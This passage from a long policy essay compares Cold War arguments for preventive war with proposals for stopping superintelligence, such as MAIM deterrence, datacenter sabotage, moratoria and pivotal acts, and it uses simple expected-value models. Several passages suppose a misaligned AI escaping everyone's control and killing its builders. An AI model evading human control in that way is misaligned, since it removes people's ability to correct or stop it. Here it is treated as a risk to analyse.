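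*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states will sabotage rivals' AI projects by default, since intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. To make this less dangerous, it recommends that governments tell each other what they will not tolerate, make the stages of escalation clear, open datacenters to verification, and avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a rush to build superintelligence.

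MAIM is therefore partly a forecast and partly advice. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), breaks the forecast into three claims.

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- Expecting this, China will act to sabotage the American effort.
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

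Each claim assumes the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all of them are true at only 34 per cent. Even at 90 per cent each, the chance that at least one is false is about one in four.

### A threat to attack first

During the Cold War, each superpower came to keep enough protected nuclear weapons to destroy the other after suffering an attack. Because each could retaliate, neither had to judge what the other was about to invent. Under MAIM, a state attacks before its rival has harmed it. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American policy research institute RAND, therefore objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he describes MAIM as a standing threat of preventive war.

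Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They write that MAD is built around retaliation while MAIM is a form of preemption, and they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that rivals would see a one-sided superintelligence project as an imminent threat to their existence. But the threat is imminent only if the project is close to success and its owner would then use the superintelligence against them. An attack on a project still years from working would be preventive, like the raid on Osirak.

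Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had already criticised MAIM within days of its publication. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, that states could consider it an act of war, and that stopping it is self-defence. General Anderson made much the same argument about a rival's air force in 1947. But he required the rival to intend an attack, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja would let a state act against a rival that sincerely meant to use its AI for peaceful purposes.

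Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives up its AI programme loses the programme, and a state that races and suffers sabotage loses the programme too, so it may as well race. A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that sabotage fails or comes too late, G the gain from getting superintelligence first, and C whatever a sabotaged state loses beyond what it would have lost by stopping. Racing is worthwhile when p × G > (1 − p) × C, or

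p > C / (G + C).

If G is 100 and C is only 5, a state should race whenever it has a better than 5 per cent chance of getting away with it. To raise that threshold to 50 per cent, its rivals would have to make C as large as G. They would have to threaten much more than a broken datacenter, and the policy would begin to look like a threat of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. By ignoring warnings, it would also show everyone else what it intended. These benefits are real, but they would only slow a race, and they do not show that a state convinced it could win would stay out.

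### Red lines and visibility

A threat works best when the other side knows what would trigger it. David Abecassis, who later helped write MIRI's draft agreement, objected that an intelligence recursion might finish in days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years, and that inspections would let states enforce earlier limits with wider margins of safety.

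They also deny that deterrence needs exact limits. No rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never specified how much damage would bring a nuclear response. Laws that require "reasonable" behaviour constrain people without defining it. However, everyone would notice if the grid failed, and a court can settle disagreements about what was reasonable. An AI company, by contrast, hands research over to its models gradually, and no court decides when the work has become fully autonomous. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents have arguably already started the early stages of this process.

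Governments would also have trouble judging how far a rival's AI development had advanced. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Rehman and colleagues feared that poor intelligence would lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race itself, and that transparency would reduce it. They are right that suspicion would exist without MAIM, but a mistaken estimate does more harm when a state has committed to attacking on the basis of such estimates. A government that expects an attack also has reason to keep inspectors away from its most valuable sites.

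Experts disagree about whether slowing the race would help. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states know little about each other's abilities. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that speed is the danger because companies and countries that hurry neglect safety and security. If MAIM worked as intended, it would allow more time for safety and security work, but it would also prolong the period Kreps considers most dangerous.

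### Dispersed targets and escalation

Mazarr argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most advanced AI projects are vulnerable, because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in datacenters too large and hot to put underground easily, and protecting them would take time that a state in an AI race does not have.

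The two sides seem to have different attacks in mind. Destroying a rival's whole AI industry might take hundreds of strikes, but a single strike might be enough to interrupt a decisive training run, if the attacker knew where it was. The interruption would only gain time, and the rival could use that time to disperse its computers. The next attack would then be harder, as governments have found when attacking nuclear programmes.

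MAIM also works better if every state leaves its AI projects exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a rival that fortified its project and refused to negotiate would confirm its "belligerent intentions". But companies also have ordinary reasons to protect datacenters, such as the threat of theft or terrorism, so another state could easily mistake caution for aggression.

Because the critical moment would be hard to identify, Rehman and colleagues expected each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack. Each side could therefore argue for acting early, before its chance was gone. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that rational states will escalate if they do not cooperate. They suggest that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, such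 as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war once it had lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models.

They hope that sabotage that escalates in stages will give warning before that point. Yet they also say that MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage is itself a deterrent. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a state whose training run fails may not know whether an enemy or a software fault was to blame. If it suspects sabotage but cannot tell who did it, it does not know whose objections to meet or what would satisfy them. The saboteur has to reveal itself to send a clear warning, and then the victim knows whom to retaliate against.

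### Burdette and Demelash on preventive attack

RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash tried to estimate when a state would be tempted to attack a rival over AGI. Their working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), addresses the politics of AGI and leaves open whether the technology will arrive. RAND later published a version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The study identifies four variables, according to *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and these correspond fairly closely to the terms of the closing-window formula.

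| Variable | What makes attack more tempting | Term in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | It will be large, fast and lasting | L, and the urgency of acting |
| Effectiveness of preventive action | Force can stop the rival's progress | s |
| Cost of preventive action | The attacker can avoid a wider war | c and w × W |
| Perceived inevitability of conflict | The rival will attack, or make extreme demands, once it is stronger | q |

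Burdette and Demelash include coercion in the last variable, so a state might attack because it fears future demands, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. They also treat the spread of the technology as important. If AGI takes years to change economies and armies, a state that falls behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to fight. If AGI can improve itself and quickly change the military balance, the pressure to attack is much greater.

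The two researchers applied these variables to three scenarios for preventive military action. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a preventive attack, if one happens, is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a rival's.

The variables suggest why. A state without AGI has to act on a forecast, against a rival that might retaliate with its full force. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and may have gained better weapons, intelligence or defences from it, which would raise s and lower c. It would also be protecting an advantage it already has, rather than trying to prevent a disadvantage that may never arise.

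This finding fits poorly with MAIM, which concentrates on the state that is behind. If sabotage fails once and a country gets AGI first, the danger of attack remains, because that country may want to stop everyone else from catching up and will be better equipped to do so. Karl Mueller, another of MAIM's critics at RAND, raises the same possibility in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

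"Unlikely" is also a judgement, since no state has ever had AGI and there are no past cases to count. The study is most useful for identifying the conditions under which war would become likely. Burdette and Demelash think leaders might go to war if they believed both that a rival's AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of an enemy committed to destroying them, and that force would prevent this without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway.

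### Why beliefs matter so much

All four variables depend on leaders' expectations. A leader must decide whether to attack before AGI has shown what it can do, because afterward it may be too late to stop it. Mueller argues that the risk of war depends less on how fast AGI approaches and what it would do than on what decision-makers believe about both. Even if no AI could disarm a nuclear power, a leader who believed that a rival's AI was about to do so might attack.

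Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Persuading leaders that AGI will transform the world may make preventive attack more likely, but saying little will leave them unprepared. MAIM's advocates face the same dilemma. Their deterrent works only if leaders believe that a rival's superintelligence would threaten their survival, which is also the belief that most favours war. Silence is hardly practical, however, because, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, the heads of AI companies already talk publicly about using AI to speed up AI research, and foreign intelligence agencies can follow what they say.

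RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or near the danger is. Truman's advisers faced some of the same uncertainty about Soviet bombs and bombers, but they knew what an atomic bomb could do.

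Mazarr sees no sign that leaders on either side currently expect a sudden defeat. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, and by most accounts Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. The Center for a New American Security's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) likewise says that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley.

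Some people in Washington are nevertheless considering attack. A CNAS report by Jacob Stokes advises the US government to rehearse, in a simulated crisis, when and how it might act to block a Chinese AGI. Stokes also thinks that after a surprise Chinese breakthrough the United States should consider extreme measures, including strikes on datacenters before China has AGI. In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, former Pentagon AI official Mark Beall calls the idea of bombing datacenters irresponsible. He warns that it is "taking hold in capitals around the world", but names no government that has adopted it.

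### Would nuclear-armed states attack each other?

The two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to think this would deter them from attacking each other's AI programmes. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attacker might not be able to eliminate the other side's programme, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would succeed. It is also hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power to stop what looks like harmless research.

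They suggest that a government might overcome this reluctance and accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, if doing so could stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. This would be most likely if the government could plainly see that the rival's best AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Disbelief would then no longer protect against an attack, just as the danger seemed greatest. The inspections proposed as part of MAIM would reduce mistaken attacks by making such progress easier to see, but they might also bring on a crisis that would otherwise have come later.

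A crisis over Taiwan could also lead to war. China claims the island, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The crisis could begin over sovereignty and become more dangerous because each side also feared losing the AI race, even if neither government had decided on a preventive war over AI.

How much risk a nuclear power should accept depends on what it could lose. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon, whose work on the commitment problem helps explain preventive war, argues that AGI would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy almost all its weapons at once, in an attack it could not have rehearsed under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random and cut its systems off from outside networks. Building a perfect missile defence would be even harder, because an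 enemy could overwhelm it with decoys or deliver bombs by other means, such as smuggling.

Fearon argues that the country that got AGI first might become richer and win wars against weaker states, but could not safely invade a well-armed nuclear power or force it to give up anything vital. This would make L much smaller than MAIM assumes. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two other critics of MAIM, doubt that either the United States or China could get far enough ahead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

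Rendall and colleagues do not think anyone can settle in advance whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They write that people speculating about it might be like gorillas wondering how human beings could defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidently predicting dominance as well as confidently denying it. Fearon's argument is strongest for an AI that helps a government fight a war. It applies much less to an AI that has escaped everyone's control, because nuclear weapons would not deter such an AI if it did not care about the cities they threatened.

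### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, starts from a different forecast. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment gives one country complete dominance. He thinks separate dangers, such as an AI-designed pathogen or a system that escapes control, are more serious prospects than sudden conquest, and that attacking another country's datacenters would not protect anyone from them. His strategy has four parts.

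- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and show restraint in how they use new AI capabilities.
- The United States improves its intelligence on foreign AI programmes and on signs of misuse or loss of control.
- It keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- It protects its infrastructure and prepares its population for AI-related disasters, while hiding, dispersing and defending its AI sites.

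The promises in the first part face the same commitment problem as a promise not to exploit superintelligence. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for them to work alone, and relies on the other parts to make an attack less attractive even if a promise fails. Restraint could still matter more than promises, because a foreign government that fears for its country's survival will look at how the United States uses the advantages it already has. A record of using them to subjugate others would be hard to explain away.

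Mueller identifies three kinds of ways a state can avert an attack on its AGI development. It can protect or hide its projects so that an attack would fail, threaten retaliation so that a rival would lose too much by attacking, or offer transparency and shared technology so that a rival has less reason to attack. Retaliation is the least reliable against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), he and a RAND colleague mostly develop the protective approach. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. Their model is again the Cold War, when the superpowers became safer by making sure neither could gain much from striking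 first.

A resilient AI industry makes an attack on it less likely to succeed. That is good if the main danger is a needless war between rivals, but bad if it is a project about to lose control of its AI, because outsiders will find that project harder to stop too. Yudkowsky would have governments keep datacenters few, monitored and easy to shut down, while Mazarr and Mueller would have them dispersed and defended. People who disagree about this usually do so because they disagree about how likely alignment is to fail.

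Game theory gives some idea of when restraint could last. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses several game models of the race to work out the players' likely choices and what they would gain or lose. A simple example shows how two states can end up sabotaging each other although both would be better off if neither did. Suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back. If only one sabotages the other, the saboteur gets 12 and the victim 0, and if both do it, each gets 3. Each state gets more by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both do it and end up with 3 instead of 10.

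Root extends the analysis to risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI, and finds that these could make cooperation possible. If sabotage in the example also raised a shared danger that reduced the saboteur's payoff by 5, the saboteur would get only 7 from attacking a rival that held back, less than the 10 it already had. Holding back would then be stable as long as each side expected the other to do the same. This depends largely on whether both governments believe that the shared danger is real and that hostility makes it worse.

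The leaders of the United States and China discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. CNAS wants American diplomats to put AGI on the agenda for those talks. It also advises the US government to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer China's AGI if China builds it first.

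## How the nuclear and AI arguments compare

The table compares five proposals. Russell's threat has its own column, so "preventive war" here means an attack without conditions, as General Anderson wanted in 1950.

| | Preventive war | Russell's threat | Pivotal act | Enforced moratorium | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | A Soviet atomic attack, or Soviet domination | A later war with atomic bombs on both sides | Misaligned AI, whoever builds it | Misaligned superintelligence, whoever builds it | A rival that dominates through AI or loses control of it |
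| Attacker | The United States | A Western alliance | Whoever first has a powerful AI, perhaps a company | Any member of the treaty | Any rival state |
| Target | The Soviet Union | The Soviet Union, if it refuses the terms | Every other advanced AI project | A project that breaks the ban, after other measures fail | A project that seems close to dominance |
| Cost | Millions of deaths, and probably Western Europe | No deaths if the Soviets accept, the same war if they refuse | Unknown if the AI is aligned, everyone's death if it is not | The benefits of better AI, and few deaths from a strike unless it starts a war | Wrecked projects and a risk of war |
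| Aftermath | An American monopoly and a devastated country to run | A world authority that alone holds atomic bombs | One group decides who may build AGI | Inspections, perhaps for decades | More spying and sabotage |
| Authority | None; Truman and Eisenhower rejected it | None; Russell spoke for himself | None; the group would decide alone | None yet; a treaty could supply it, but only among members | None; each state would decide for itself |

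No government is known to have adopted any of the five proposals. MAIM may not need adopting, since *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI states.

### What the arguments share

All five rely on the claim that the time to act is limited. Russell and Anderson wanted to act before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, or at least before it had many. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that the longer governments wait to ban superintelligence, the harder it will be to stop a country that ignores the ban, because chips and training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues add that a late ban would have to be more intrusive, because once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control who runs it as well as who trains the next one.

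Hendrycks and colleagues make the comparison with the 1940s themselves. They write that a bid for dominance through AI could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes", and they cite Russell as a precedent, saying that he proposed preventive nuclear strikes. In public, Russell proposed only a conditional threat, which makes him a better precedent for MAIM than they suggest. Lackey asked whether the other side would have believed Russell's threat, and the same question applies to MAIM.

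The window for preventive action is harder to identify with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. In 1949 American and British weather planes collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the result until they had more evidence. The Modern War Institute doubts that anything will provide similar evidence when someone first runs a superintelligence. Supporters of a ban conclude that governments should stop well short of the danger, because nobody can say where it begins. But the same uncertainty means that a government could bomb a project that was never close to being dangerous.

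Advocates in both periods have also tended to be nearly certain of what will happen if nobody acts. Russell and von Neumann were confident of war with the Soviet Union, and Yudkowsky is as confident that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues instead argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is enough to justify action, and that the nuclear industry already takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Russell could not have argued this way, because a war that would kill tens of millions is hard to justify as a way to avoid a one-in-ten chance of a somewhat worse war.

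In both periods, advocates have described their use of force as defence by dating the start of the conflict from the enemy's preparations rather than its attack. For Anderson the conflict began when an enemy built an air force, and for MAIM's supporters it begins when a rival makes a bid for dominance. The moratorium's supporters date it earliest, from the building of a large computer cluster by people who may wish nobody any harm.

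### A danger to its own builder

A Soviet bomb threatened Americans and protected Russians, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who built it. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AI race: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of the AI. They regard only the last as new. A state that won the race could end up ruling the others, but if it lost control of its AI, the AI might rule instead.

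This changes a government's reasons for keeping an agreement. Suppose it values a halt that both sides keep at 0, winning the race at 100, losing it at −100 and human extinction at −1,000. Let m be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it and everyone dies. A government that secretly broke the halt, and was sure to win, could expect

100 × (1 − m) − 1,000 × m.

This is positive only when m is below about 9 per cent. Above that, the government would keep the halt out of self-interest, even if it could cheat without being caught. Nobody in Moscow or Washington thought an atomic bomb had a 9 per cent chance of killing its owners, so for them m was close to zero and cheating was in their interest.

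The result holds only while the other side is also holding back. If m is 10 per cent and a rival is already racing, a government that stays out has an expected payoff of −190, because it either loses the race or dies with everyone else. If it joins, with an even chance of winning and no change in m, its expected payoff is −100. It will therefore join, although both sides would have preferred the halt. Scher and colleagues give Elon Musk as a real example of this reasoning. He has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and has indicated that he is building it because others would do so without him.

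Governments' beliefs about m also matter. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation that the United States start a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. To someone who thinks this way, superintelligence looks much like the bomb did in 1945, a prize that is dangerous only in the wrong hands. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

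Advocates of a moratorium can therefore try to persuade the target, an option that advocates of preventive war lacked. Nobody could have persuaded Stalin not to build the bomb by arguing that it would harm Russia, but a government that came to believe m was 20 per cent might stop its own companies without being threatened. Scher and colleagues also think a halt could attract governments that aren't worried about misalignment, because it would slow mass unemployment, the misuse of AI and the disruption of the military balance.

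### Small strikes and long bans

The American war plan of 1949 called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 cities, whereas one conventional missile might disable a datacenter. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building datacenters far from cities so that an attack would endanger fewer people. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper that calls a race to superintelligence self-defeating, points out that concentrating a state's project in one heavily guarded place would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

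A small first strike could still lead to a much larger war. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up fighting. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* criticized Yudkowsky's TIME article, saying he wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his measures might cause. A small strike is also easier to order. A president might approve a raid on one building without having decided to risk a war, which Truman could not have done with an attack using 133 atomic bombs.

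Governments could also deny an AI project equipment instead of bombing it. American companies design most AI chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them in a couple of plants. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. The MIRI team argues that if the United States, China and their close allies acted together, other countries could not produce the most advanced chips, and the ones they already had would gradually wear out. In the late 1940s, the United States had little remaining trade with the Soviet Union to cut off.

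But Scher and colleagues expect a ban to be necessary for decades, until researchers have been solving alignment problems successfully for years. If a ban has a 2 per cent chance of breaking down each year, its chance of surviving thirty years is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent. If the yearly risk is 5 per cent, the chance falls to about 21 per cent. In the closing-window formula, s must include the chance that the ban lasts, because a strike that saves a ban for only three years has not prevented extinction.

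A victory over the Soviet Union would also have needed lasting enforcement, but a single failure would not necessarily have been fatal, as it could be under an AI moratorium. A partial moratorium might be worse than none. The MIRI team acknowledges that if only some countries join, the cautious ones slow down while the reckless ones keep going. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, someone else would catch up in a couple of years.

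### One rule for everyone

The war Anderson advocated would have preserved the American nuclear monopoly. Russell wanted an international authority to hold the bombs eventually, but the West would have kept them while the Soviet government decided whether to agree. A pivotal act would also create a monopoly, though whoever held that monopoly may want to use it only once.

The moratorium, in contrast, would also bind the countries that enforce it. The United States would give up the most because it is ahead, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of its lead among the drawbacks. Binding both sides equally eases the commitment problem, because neither has to trust the other to treat it well once the other is stronger. Enforcement would still be unequal, since at first only the United States and China would judge violations.

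*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States, if it gained a decisive advantage from AI, could try to show other countries that it would not use its systems to trample them, which might give them enough confidence not to start a preventive war. The paper claims only that restraint is plausible enough to weigh against other options. The strategy would require Beijing to rely on American goodwill for as long as the advantage lasted. The Soviets rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it would have left them in that position for a few years.

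### When the loss is everyone

In the first worked example, a strike killed 20 million people and had an even chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill 100 million. It reduced expected deaths only if q, the chance of that catastrophe without a strike, was above 40 per cent. Now suppose that the catastrophe is human extinction and change nothing else. L becomes about 8,000 million, and the condition c < s × q × L is

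20 million < 0.5 × q × 8,000 million,

or q > 0.005. The threshold has fallen from 40 per cent to 0.5 per cent, because the loss is 80 times as large.

An advocate can reasonably see this as the main strength of the AI argument. Risk estimates as different as 5 per cent and 50 per cent are both far above the threshold. At 10 per cent, the strike would save 400 million lives on average and kill 20 million people. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an online discussion of the TIME article, one reader put the risk at about 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky's proposals were "deranged" at that level. Another replied that 1 per cent of 8 billion people is 80 million. Under the formula, the reply is correct, because a strike that worked half the time would save 40 million of them on average, twice as many as it would kill.

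The formula can now justify almost anything. At a q of 10 per cent, it justifies a strike that kills 399 million people. At 50 per cent, it justifies one that kills nearly 2 billion, a toll that would mean nuclear war. If L also includes people who have not been born, there is hardly any limit to the deaths it can justify. Counting a trillion future lives, a government could justify killing a billion people to remove a 0.4 per cent risk, even if the strike had only a 50 per cent chance of success. Philosophers call this pattern Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets a man to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so enormous that even a minute chance of it seems worth the price.

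The threshold has also dropped below any probability that people can estimate. A forecaster who has seen many similar events may be able to tell a 0.5 per cent risk from a 0.05 per cent one, but nobody has seen a case of superintelligence. That difference would determine whether the strike could be expected to save more people than it killed.

A very large L magnifies the harm from mistakes as well as the benefit of success. If q is 2 per cent, the strike saves 80 million lives on average and kills 20 million people, for a net gain of 60 million lives. But if a failed strike leads the target country to rebuild in secret and take less care, the later risk might rise from 2 to 3.5 per cent. The extra expected deaths would then be 0.5 × 0.015 × 8,000 million, or 60 million, which cancels the gain. Iraq's response to the Osirak raid suggests that such an effect is plausible. No intelligence agency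 could say in advance whether the risk would rise by one percentage point or two.

Other people can put enormous numbers on the opposite side. A reader in the same discussion pointed out that, for anyone who believes only superintelligence can cure ageing, a thirty-year ban would mean the loss of between 1.9 and 3.8 billion lives. That belief is speculative, but so is much of what goes into q, and anyone who accepts one speculation because the stakes are high has no obvious ground for rejecting the other.

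The low threshold does show that governments should be willing to do a lot to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and Scher and colleagues are right that they already do this for much smaller dangers. That is a good argument for inspections, research and limits on training, which kill nobody and which governments can reverse if they prove mistaken. It is a much weaker argument for an airstrike, because the case for one depends on small changes in risk that nobody can measure.

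### Coercion without force in 2026

In 2026 the American government tried some of the measures that lie between persuasion and airstrikes. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence before any foreigner, anywhere in the world, could use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not screen out foreigners at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

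Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and did not explain the government's concern in any detail. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against use in hacking. It considered the flaw minor and said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new models. But it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

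The government had not published the order, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called its breadth unprecedented. Its legal basis was uncertain. The Commerce Department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the order went beyond the law. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

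Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration's framework for such models is voluntary only in name.

So a government can take a leading company's best models away from the public within hours by sending a letter. This supports Critch's view that states, rather than a company with a pivotal act, are the natural ones to stop dangerous AI. The support is limited, because the order restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. Officials were also worried about hackers rather than about losing control of an AI, and Anthropic obeyed because it was American.

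The November rule was aimed at other countries. From 19 November, anyone who supplies advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a datacenter that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That is roughly 750 H100s, while MIRI's draft treaty would allow 16 outside monitored facilities. Datacenters that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government fears that buyers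 will pass them on.

BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the November rule, said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing export controls by renting chips in third countries. Those controls exist to keep an American edge over China in AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A moratorium would need much the same tools, such as licences, records of who uses a datacenter and pressure on countries that resell chips. But the rule does not limit what American companies may train, so it does not offer Beijing the equal terms Yudkowsky called for.

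Export controls will also work for only a limited time. They depend on China being unable to make the most advanced chips, and China is trying to copy every step of chipmaking, though the MIRI team describes its progress as slow. Each new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy Chinese chips, and once those are good enough, Washington will lose its main way of slowing China's AI projects without attacking them.

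## Why preventive war was not adopted, and what that implies for AI proposals

People who draw a lesson for AI from the American decision often treat three claims as one: that no American government adopted preventive war, that the war could not have worked, and that it would have been wrong. The first is a matter of record. The second is a guess about a war that nobody fought, and the third is a moral judgement that could be right even if the war would have gone as General Anderson promised. A government might refuse a workable plan out of complacency, or refuse a wicked plan only because it has too few bombers, so the refusal alone doesn't prove that the plan would have failed or that it was wicked. The refusal does give some evidence of what holds governments back.

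Scholars give four main explanations for why preventive war was not adopted: a moral norm, democratic politics, military weakness, and an alternative that governments could accept. These explanations lead to different expectations about AI.

### A norm against striking first

The simplest explanation is that Americans thought it wrong to start a war. Gentile gives this as part of the reason, and quotes Truman's later remark that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." The Office of Net Assessment study calls moral aversion probably the most important reason. According to Blackwell's review, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Quester argued in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) that the United States let its monopoly lapse because a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood.

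In *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*, Silverstone (2003) tested this explanation and found it only partly right. His best evidence comes from 1950, when Truman and his advisers rejected preventive war in moral terms. George Marshall, who became Secretary of Defense that September, argued that the moral advantage of not attacking outweighed any military gain. Silverstone thinks nobody can tell whether morality restrained the United States before 1949, because it had so few bombs that its moral limits "were never truly put to the test". Some people also thought morality favoured an attack, including the writer James Burnham, who argued that if war was coming anyway, a sudden blow that saved lives was a moral duty.

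Eisenhower is the hardest case for this explanation because he treated preventive war as an open question. Late in 1953 Winston Churchill remarked to him that if the West really believed the Russians meant to destroy it, perhaps it should act before they had as many bombs as America. Eisenhower replied that "it ought to be considered." In June 1954 he reminded the National Security Council that he had asked more than once, and never facetiously, whether the country should get ready to fight the Soviet Union. Silverstone attributes his eventual refusal to practical reasons: the Soviets would retaliate and kill millions of Americans, nobody knew what to do with the world after such a victory, and Congress could not secretly debate and declare a war. That account may be too narrow, since Eisenhower told reporters in August 1954 that he had moral objections too.

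Silverstone presented his paper in February 2003, a month before American forces invaded Iraq. Congress had already authorised the war, with 77 per cent of the Senate and 69 per cent of the House in favour. Most supporters admitted that the threat was hard to prove and not immediate. Nearly all the opponents who objected to attacking without an imminent threat were liberals, and many other liberals voted for the war. Silverstone considers Iraq a fairer test of the norm against preventive war than the Soviet Union, because attacking the Soviet Union would have meant killing enormous numbers of civilians with nuclear weapons. He later wrote a book on how the norm, "once unassailable", had become powerless by 2003, according to Carnegie Council's *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007).

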